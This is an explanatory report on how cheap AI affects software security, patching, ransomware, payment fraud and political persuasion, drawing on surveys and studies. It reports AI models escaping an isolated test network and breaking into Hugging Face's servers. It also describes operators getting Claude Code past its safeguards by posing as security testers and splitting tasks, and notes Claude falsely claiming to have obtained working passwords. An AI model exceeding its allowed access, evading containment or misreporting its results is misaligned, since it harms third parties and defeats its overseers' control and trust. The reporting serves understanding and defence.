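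The share was much smaller at curl, which is written in C. Stenberg reckons that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of its 81 flaws from 2026. Cheap AI has made it feasible to translate existing code into such a language. One person claimed to have used AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust for $8,600. The rewrite took about three weeks, during which the original project made more than 200 bug fixes that the copy lacked. Stenberg opposes such rewrites, arguing that writing software was never the difficult part and that it stays reliable because a community maintains it.

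In formal verification, programmers write a precise specification of what the software must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof, which covers all inputs rather than the limited set tried in ordinary testing. This comes close to the full coverage that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires for defenders to gain the advantage eventually.

Proving mathematically that software meets its specification takes so much work that it has so far been limited to small, critical programs. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed such a proof in 2009 for about 8,700 lines of C, and it took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, curl's 185,000 lines would take more than 400. AI could greatly reduce this work by writing the proofs, and its mistakes would do little harm because the checking program would reject a faulty proof.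 But a proof guarantees only what the specification covers. If the specification for a bank's website omits the rule that customers must not see each other's accounts, software that breaks this rule can still pass.

Since some flaws will survive all these methods, Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that an attacker needs more than one flaw to succeed. A company can put a filter in front of an application to block attacks before they reach the flaw, and separate the application's parts so that an intruder in one cannot enter the others. Cloudflare sells such protection, so it benefits if companies follow this advice. The reasoning is still sound, because a barrier that works against many attacks gives programmers time to test a patch properly.

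## What happens to organisations that cannot patch quickly?

Organisations remain exposed to a flaw until they install the patch for it. In March 2017, the American credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in a free tool it used to build web applications. Its staff patched nearly everything within days but missed one old application. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone recount that attackers got in about two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on some 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep a full list of its software and machines, but the company had not done so.

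Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching. The term also covers large firms such as Equifax, which had a security department and regular audits.

### Why attackers ignored so many weak targets

Most trailing-edge organisations have never suffered anything like the Equifax breach. Murphy and Stone argue that they were safe mainly because attacking them was not profitable. Until recently, an attack needed a skilled person at nearly every step. Such people were scarce, many could earn a good living legally, and the police sometimes caught those who turned to crime.

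Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in V if it succeeds. A criminal who only wants money will attack if

pV > c.

If each attempt takes $5,000 of skilled work and one in ten succeeds, attackers profit only from victims worth more than $50,000 to them. AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 in computing with the closed models it priced. At that cost and the same success rate, the threshold falls to $850, which would make many dental surgeries and village schools profitable targets. The real threshold is higher because someone still has to negotiate with victims and launder the money, but AI may reduce some of that work too.

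AI could also weaken the other two restraints by coaching people who lack the skills and by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for reused code, working hours that suggest a time zone, and governments with a motive. An AI system can write new code and work around the clock, and if many more people can attack, motive is less useful for narrowing the list of suspects.

One objection is that attackers hold back for a different reason, to avoid provoking a government into pursuing them. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to maintain when there are many attackers, and that attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 later said they had not meant to cause widespread disruption.

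Attackers can also exploit a flaw sooner after it becomes public. While helping to build a test of AI hacking, either Murphy or Stone exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions of the flaws and the history of changes to the code. That model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones.

Many British organisations would be too slow. Murphy and Stone cite the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40% used two-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone, and only 19% had trained their staff in security during the previous year. A year later, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology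 and the Home Office, put the three figures at 34%, 47% and 19%. Among large businesses, 90% use two-factor authentication and 84% train staff.

The survey did not show the predicted surge in attacks. The share of businesses reporting any breach or attack stayed at 43%, and the share reporting ransomware, in which criminals lock up files and demand payment, fell from 3% to 1%. But organisations can report only the attacks they notice, and the interviews took place between August and December 2025, before Mythos Preview and the open-weight models that followed it. The survey is therefore a useful baseline for judging the prediction later.

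### Half the users install the fixes

In the example with ten flaws, an attack succeeds about 9% of the time if the attacker and the software's maker each find any given flaw 99% of the time. But that figure applies only to a user who installs every fix. A user who installs none still has all ten flaws, and the attacker almost certainly knows at least one of them. If half of users install the fixes, an attack on a randomly chosen user succeeds with probability

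0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 55%.

If only 34% had installed them, the probability would be 69%.

If both sides have poor tools and find each flaw only 10% of the time, attacks succeed 61% of the time against users who install the fixes and 65% of the time against those who don't, so neglecting updates adds little risk. With the better tools, the figures are 9% and nearly 100%. The same improvement in AI makes users who install fixes much safer and those who don't much less safe, and an average over all users hides this difference.

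### What AI-run intrusions have looked like

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that the AI did 80-90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

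The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. They relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Claude sometimes made things up, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack went on long enough to trigger its monitoring. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This upstream limit worked, but it would not have if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

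AI models, not a human attacker, started the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for solutions to the test. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), they took under 13 hours to get from their first foothold there to control of several groups of servers.

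Hugging Face found the intrusion before the developer knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, connected the signs of a break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen passwords and digital access keys. The agents had reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models or data it offers to the public.

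Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company made the connection on 20 July. Willison notes that it did so when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI could have intervened earlier. One of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

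Limits on AI models also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, it first used commercial models, which refused because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready, though it does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards. Programmes that vet defenders before an emergency could solve the same problem without open weights.

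Few trailing-edge organisations could have responded this way. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and had the hardware to run a large model. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 25% of British businesses, and 21% of the smallest, have a formal incident response plan.

### Why hospitals and utilities patch slowly

Some organisations patch slowly for good reasons. A hospital usually cannot update the computer in a scanner until the manufacturer has checked that the scanner will still be safe and approved the change. A power station or waterworks runs day and night, so engineers may have to wait for planned maintenance before restarting the computers that control it. This equipment can also stay in use for decades, long after anyone has stopped writing patches for its software.

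In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed allowed attackers to steal sensitive information from servers that used OpenSSL, a free library that much of the internet uses for encryption. The fix was simple, and users of web servers and browsers could install it quickly. But OpenSSL was also inside other products, such as industrial control systems, whose owners had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that it never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

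AI can speed up some of this work by writing and testing patches. It can also keep an inventory of an organisation's machines, which might have found Equifax's forgotten application. It helps much less when a waterworks cannot shut down to install a patch, or when the manufacturer of the equipment no longer exists. For these organisations, faster discovery of flaws mostly gives attackers more known ways in.

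### Protection that does not depend on patches

An organisation can keep vulnerable equipment on a separate network, so that an attacker who enters through an office email account cannot reach it. This protects against both known and undiscovered flaws, but it fails if something connects the two networks. OpenAI's test computers were supposed to be isolated, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had access to the internet. The models exploited that service to reach the internet themselves. A waterworks creates a similar connection, which it has to guard, when it lets a supplier log in remotely to maintain its pumps.

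Organisations can also limit what an intruder gains from one compromised machine. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, observes that the agents at Hugging Face relied mostly on stolen credentials once they could run code. It recommends giving each program only the access it needs, using credentials that expire quickly and watching for automated accounts that behave strangely. Organisations can take these measures without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, but someone has to set them up and maintain them.

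Smaller organisations can pay someone else to patch for them. A business that uses an online service for its email or accounts gets patches when the provider installs them, usually much sooner than if it ran the software itself. Nearly half of British businesses (48%) already have an outside security provider, according to DSIT and the Home Office. But many customers then depend on the same company, so one break-in can harm them all. Only 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

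Software companies can better protect even customers who pay no attention to security by turning on automatic updates and two-factor authentication by default. When buying software, 12% of British businesses do not consider security at all, and another 38% say it is not a major concern because they buy from established companies. Changing the defaults probably gives more protection for the same effort than persuading each small firm to act, though it does little for equipment that nobody supports any more.

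When everything else fails, people may be able to work without computers. Nurses can keep paper records, and engineers can open valves by hand. Manual operation keeps its value as AI improves, because a more capable attacker does not make a hand-operated valve less reliable. But it is slow, it needs more staff, and people forget how to do it unless they practise. Some modern systems, such as a hospital's digital scanners, have no manual version.

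Money is the main obstacle to most of these measures. A company that loses its customers' data bears only part of the cost, so Murphy and Stone want governments to set minimum security standards and let people sue companies that fall short. They also propose subsidised security audits for small organisations, which might not notice the threat of a lawsuit. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They regard this as far less burdensome than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. But a school would still need someone to fix the weaknesses that testing found.

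### Recovering from ransomware

WannaCry, a ransomware program, spread around the world in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch. By Murphy and Stone's account, it infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses, though victims paid only about $250,000. The attack would probably have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to slow it down.

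WannaCry badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service, one of its many victims. Four years later, the attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South. In both cases, much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the organisation's security, and a payment to the NHS could not undo a patient's delayed operation.

The best preparation is to keep a recent copy of the files where the attacker cannot reach it. In the survey by DSIT and the Home Office, 74% of British businesses kept backups with a cloud service and 48% kept them in some other way. These figures probably overstate how many could recover, because ransomware can lock a backup that is permanently connected to the network. An organisation that has never practised recovering may also take much longer than it expects to rebuild its machines and restore the data in the right order. Backups also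 don't stop criminals from threatening to publish files they have stolen.

The speed of recovery often matters more than whether recovery is possible. A shop may survive a week without its computers, but patients can die within hours if a hospital loses its systems. One large British transport company told the survey's interviewers that it had chosen to spend money on faster recovery instead of insurance. Other organisations valued their insurers mostly for advice and access to specialists. About 47% of businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, but only 10% have a policy specifically for them, and 22% of the people responsible for security did not know whether their business was insured.

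Across all types of cyberattack, the cost to most victims is small. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and only one in twenty put it above £4,000. DSIT and the Home Office warn that very expensive incidents are too rare for a survey of this size to measure well. A few such incidents can account for much of the total cost, so the median is a poor guide to it. These figures also leave out harm to patients and customers.

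Recovery could also slow if attacks become more common. Suppose a country's specialists can restore 100 organisations a month. With 50 victims a month, everyone gets help at once. If cheap AI triples the number of victims to 150, the queue grows by 50 every month, and after six months a new victim waits three months. Murphy and Stone expect such a shortage, since security staff are already scarce and organisations tend to start hiring only after an attack. AI may let each specialist do more, as it did at Hugging Face, but a hospital can count on that only if it arranges the help in advance.

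## Can banks, platforms and the public keep up with AI-assisted fraud?

Patches and backups do little against a criminal who persuades people to hand over their money. Such a scam has four steps. The criminal contacts a potential victim, persuades them of something false, gets them to pay, and then launders the money by moving it on until nobody can trace or freeze it.

AI makes it much easier for scammers to contact people. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, in any common language, without the mistakes that used to give them away. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, saw 62% more attempted scams at nine British financial institutions in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). It is unclear how much of that increase came from AI.

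AI also makes scams more convincing. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes FBI warnings about fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

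The last two steps have changed less. Criminals can use AI to forge the documents needed to open an account, but the money still has to leave the victim's account and reach one that the criminal controls, often through a "mule", a person who lends or sells the use of an account.

### Can people recognise a fake?

For their 2024 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. For some volunteers, an AI system looked up the person online and wrote a tailored message without human help. Of these volunteers, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

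With about a hundred people split among four groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference between AI and experts. It also measured clicks rather than financial losses. But the experts' messages took far more work, so the main effect of AI may be to let criminals tailor every message. The experiment used models from 2024, and open-weight models have since overtaken them, so withholding new models would not take this ability away from criminals.

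People are not much better at recognising synthetic voices. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues found that 529 listeners spotted fake speech 73% of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested newer voice clones in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time.

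Fake faces are at least as hard to spot. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*, asked 315 people to sort real photographs from generated ones. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, given training and feedback, reached 59%. The study used still images, and a live video call offers more clues, but the fakes have improved since 2022.

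Teaching people to listen for a robotic tone is therefore a poor defence. It is safer to check by a route the caller does not control, such as hanging up and ringing the person back on a known number, because this works equally well against a perfect imitation.

### How much fraud involves AI?

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, in more than a million complaints to the FBI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, and $8.6 billion of losses overall.

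The FBI says its AI figures could be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and someone who receives a fluent message cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The true share could be many times higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the use of AI in scams is well documented but that systematic data on its extent are limited.

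The other main official and industry totals do not count AI-assisted fraud separately. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, recorded losses of £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4% on the year before but below the £1.31 billion of 2021. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) put losses at A$2.18 billion. That was 7.8% more than in 2024 but 30% less than the peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022, just before generative AI became widely available.

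The British figures are also rough evidence that better voice cloning did not automatically lead to larger losses. Cloning should be especially useful for impersonating a company's chief executive or a bank's staff. Yet in 2025, losses to chief executive scams halved to £5.6 million, and losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% to £55.5 million. Defences against these scams may have improved faster than the imitations, or criminals may be using cloned voices elsewhere, for example in fake investment adverts.

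### Why payment is a checkpoint

A bank's checks don't depend on how convincing a fraudster's lie is, because the bank doesn't hear it. The bank can see that a customer who usually pays her rent and gas bill is about to send £8,000 to an account opened last week. The receiving bank may see that the same account has taken in money from a dozen strangers since Monday and passed all of it on within minutes. Arup's employee made 15 transfers, and someone could have questioned each one.

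Scam payments are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and that a bank's monitoring flags 80% of scams and 0.5% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 80 scams and about 5,000 genuine payments. More than 98% of the flagged payments are therefore genuine, so the bank cannot block them all. It can delay them, show a warning or call the customer, but a victim who trusts the scammer may insist on paying, and may have rehearsed what to tell the bank.

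The checkpoint works best when the bank can discover something the customer does not know. Banking statistics distinguish unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which the victim does. British banks seem to be keeping pace with unauthorised fraud. They stopped 70% of attempts by value in 2025, up from 67% in 2024, so losses fell by 5% even though the value of attempts rose by about 6%. Card fraud cost 5.7p for every £100 spent, compared with 8.4p in 2016.

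Despite that success, cases of unauthorised fraud rose by 11% to a record 3.8 million. Criminals are stealing smaller sums from more people, often by tricking them into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a purchase. Nearly all of these victims get their money back, but each has to report the fraud and replace a card.

Defences against authorised fraud are doing less well, and UK Finance recorded a 19% rise in losses to £576 million. These scams differ in whom the victim means to pay. In a redirection scam, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor or the tax office, but the criminal substitutes his own account details. In a malicious payee scam, the victim means to pay the criminal, believing him to be a broker, landlord or romantic partner.

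### Which defences have reduced losses?

Confirmation of payee is a defence against redirection scams. Before a payment goes through, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer of a mismatch. Britain's largest banks began introducing it in 2020. Losses to redirection scams fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025, but UK Finance also credits warnings and public education, so the name check's own contribution is unknown.

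The same check does not protect someone who has chosen to send money to a fake investment firm, because the name matches. Losses to malicious payee scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million, and all four types in this group reached record highs. A romance scam involves nearly ten payments on average. The first are usually small, so the payee is already familiar to the bank by the time the amounts become unusual.

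Interrupting such a scam usually takes a person. Since 2024, the FBI has been contacting people it believes are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has notified more than 8,000 victims and claims to have reduced losses by over $500 million, or roughly $60,000 each. The claimed reduction depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have paid. British bank staff can call the police to a branch when they suspect a customer is being deceived, and they made about 12,000 such calls in 2025. UK Finance says this saved customers £58.8 million, about £4,900 a call.

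Payment delays serve the same purpose by giving the victim time to talk to a friend or a fraud specialist. Staff at British payment firms describe this as "breaking the spell". Banks usually introduce delays together with new monitoring and warnings, so there is little evidence of what delays achieve on their own.

Phone companies can block some scams before they reach anyone. Australian companies reported blocking 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre, reports of scam calls were 74% lower than in 2021, and reports of scam texts were 74% lower than in 2023. The fall in reports is better evidence that blocking works than the number of blocked calls, which also rises when criminals make more calls. However, losses did not fall with the calls. MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting* notes that losses from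 scams that began online rose by 21% in 2025.

### Who pays when a scam succeeds?

Banks have known for years how to detect many mule accounts, but until recently a British bank that received stolen money rarely had to repay any of it. Suppose criminals receive £10 million a year in stolen money through accounts at one bank, and checks costing £1 million would prevent £3 million of this. If the victims or their banks bear the whole loss, the receiving bank loses £1 million by introducing the checks. If it has to repay half, the checks save it £1.5 million, which is £500,000 more than they cost.

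Britain introduced this incentive in October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) now requires payment firms to refund most victims of authorised fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms paying half each. Firms may deduct up to £100 from a claim, and may refuse it if the customer was grossly careless and not vulnerable.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams over Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent through the system.

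This seems to contradict the 19% rise that UK Finance reported, but the two organisations date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam in the year the bank closes the case, while Frontier uses the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 total probably date from before the rule. Because of the same delay, Frontier cannot yet tell whether the rule has reduced investment scams.

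The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms with very high rates might have improved anyway, but several told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds had prompted them to invest. One firm's chief executive led a review that resulted in new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money.

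There is little sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as some banks had feared. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to PSR (2026), although some told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply. Only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 had heard of the rule, so most could hardly have been relying on it.

Singapore ties liability to specific duties. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank must, for example, block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, and a phone company must filter out texts containing known malicious links. A bank that neglects its duties bears the loss. If only the phone company neglects its duties, it pays, and if both companies meet theirs, the customer pays. The framework gives companies a clear list of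 tasks but less reason to do more. It covers only phishing in which the criminal makes the payment, so it would not help someone who paid a fake broker.

Neither of these systems makes social media companies pay, although many scams begin on their sites. UK Finance traces 66% of authorised fraud cases, and 32% of the losses, to online sources. It wants technology companies to share the cost, which would benefit its members. But its argument is sound, because a platform can earn money from a fraudulent advert without bearing any of the loss. In one trial, sharing banks' intelligence with a major platform improved the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

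Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is meant to cover banks, phone companies and digital platforms together. Companies that fail in their duties can face penalties and claims from victims, but the law does not promise automatic refunds. Parliament passed it in February 2025, but by March 2026 the government had not designated the industries it would apply to, and Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* complained that the law was "gathering dust".

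### Where the criminals go instead

When one defence is strong, criminals look for a weaker one. Britain's refund rule does not cover payments abroad. Personal losses through these payments had been stable for several years, but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also leaves out, rose from about £59 million to £153 million. They were already growing before the rule, so criminals moving away from covered payments can explain only part of the increase. Transfers within the same bank are another gap. The number of fraudulent ones nearly quadrupled in 2025, although losses were still only £9.2 million.

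Displacement could cancel much of the rule's benefit. Frontier weighed the £73 million reduction against £44-56 million a year in extra costs for payment firms, which leaves a gain of £17-29 million. If scams that take longer to come to light fell by the same proportion, the gain would be £18 million larger. But if the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million, even with that £18 million included. Frontier still thinks the rule was worthwhile, since fraud would probably have grown without it.

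Criminals in Australia have also changed how they contact people, moving from texts to the internet. CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* warns that the new framework will not cover some of the online channels they now prefer.

Closing one gap is still worthwhile if the remaining ones are less profitable or easier to close later. When Britain adopted bank cards with chips, criminals used copies of the older magnetic stripes in countries that had not yet done so. As those countries adopted chips too, the copies became less useful. Losses to counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. But the whole process took more than a decade, and AI-assisted scammers can change their methods within days.

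### Payments that nobody can reverse

Cryptocurrency removes the bank from the final transfer, so no institution can recall coins once a victim has sent them to a criminal's wallet. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts American losses involving cryptocurrency at $11.3 billion, more than half of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

Most victims still have to buy the coins with ordinary money, which gives another chance to stop the scam. Australia has more than 2,000 machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency, and its financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, estimated that 85% of their heaviest users were scam victims or people moving criminals' money. Police in Tasmania found that the top 15 users there were all victims. AUSTRAC has since limited cash transactions to A$5,000 and required scam warnings. A limit works even on a victim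 who fully believes the scammer, though a patient scammer can ask for several smaller payments.

### Can a bank still tell who is opening an account?

Deepfakes threaten a bank's identity checks more directly when criminals use them to open accounts. Many banks let customers join remotely by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. A criminal can forge the document and then use an injection attack, which feeds a generated video into the bank's app as though it came from the phone's camera. Asking the applicant to turn their head is weak protection if software can animate the fake in real time. A bank can instead read the digitally signed data on a passport's chip, or check that the images come from the camera, but not every customer has a suitable passport or phone.

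BioCatch says that criminals already use such methods, and that reports of mule activity at the institutions it monitors rose by 16% in 2025. Official British figures show that losses from criminals opening card accounts in other people's names fell from £31.8 million in 2023 to £16.1 million in 2025. But those figures leave out accounts opened only to receive stolen money, and a bank may never learn that the customer behind such an account was fake. Receiving banks are now liable for refunds, which gives them a reason to identify these customers.

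### Victims who are never repaid

A refund moves the loss from the victim to a bank, and the criminal usually keeps the money. British firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims in the first year of the rule. Refunds therefore make fraud easier for society to tolerate, but they make it less profitable only if they also lead banks to prevent more of it.

Many victims get nothing back. Consumers made about 438,300 claims to British firms in the rule's first 18 months, and firms judged 301,500 of them refundable. Victims recovered 88% of the money in those refundable claims. UK Finance puts the share returned across all authorised fraud in 2025, including payments outside the rule, at 61%. The share was 48% for investment scams, which can take someone's retirement savings, and 20% for scams that impersonate a chief executive, whose victims are mostly businesses. A survey cited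 by Frontier found that only half of victims ask for a refund.

Some victims then lose money again. Criminals posing as lawyers or officials contact people who have lost cryptocurrency and offer to recover it for a fee. Some have impersonated staff of the FBI's complaint centre. ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency scams* reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion.

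## Does AI disinformation outrun the defences against it?

Fraud victims can usually see that they have lost money, but someone who believes a false story about a candidate may never learn that it was false, and no record shows how many votes the story changed. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread deliberately, while misinformation also includes honest mistakes. AI could make both worse by increasing the amount of false content, making it more persuasive, or helping it reach more people, and a defence against one of these effects may not reduce the others.

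### More content for the same amount of attention

The supply of AI-generated content has grown, and Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) reports that it is now prevalent across most social media sites. PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn* describes fake clips of cats diving at the Olympics and rabbits on a trampoline, each with hundreds of millions of views. But people watch those clips for fun, so their popularity is weak evidence of how widely political lies spread.

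Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued early on that a larger supply of false stories would matter little, because demand and attention limit their effect. False stories were already free, plentiful and mostly ignored. A small, vocal group, typically strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, reads most of them and already had no trouble finding enough. AI does not give anyone more time to read, and a story has no effect until someone sees it.

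Simon and colleagues made a similar argument about quality, pointing out that AI can also improve reliable journalism, which people in wealthy democracies read far more of. If someone reads 50 reliable stories for every false one, making reliable stories just 1% more appealing adds half a story to her reading, as much as making false stories 50% more appealing. They cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to offset the increase in reliable reading.

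Their argument concerns averages, which can hide harm to particular people. A thousand abusive messages might drive an election official out of her job without changing what the average citizen reads. The evidence also comes mostly from rich democracies with many news outlets, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

### Evidence from elections

The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote, were an early test. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. But *Don't Panic Yet*, a later essay by Simon and Altay, concludes that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur. Older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more.

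According to the essay, this is partly because campaigns of any kind persuade people very little. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Foreign propaganda seems to have done no better. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

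These are good reasons to expect a small effect, but they are not direct measurements of what AI did in 2024. An effect too small to detect could still decide a close election. Most of the AI content in those campaigns was material to watch or read, such as videos and articles, whereas the strongest experimental results since then come from AI that converses with people.

### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

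In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a chat that lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

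A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than one point. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

Many of those facts were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the errors do not seem to have made it more persuasive. Another model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

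Propagandists do not need the largest models. In one study, researchers used a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies each time from a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so anyone copying the method would need similar data. Even so, limits on the most advanced models would probably not keep persuasive AI away from a well-organised campaign.

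Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the experiments on political opinions, AI moved people about 13 points more than the control conversation, and every group of humans did worse:

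| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been due to chance.

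AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Talking to an AI also led people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group, while talking to a professional fundraiser led them to give about 7 pence more than the control group.

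### How long does it last, and who listens?

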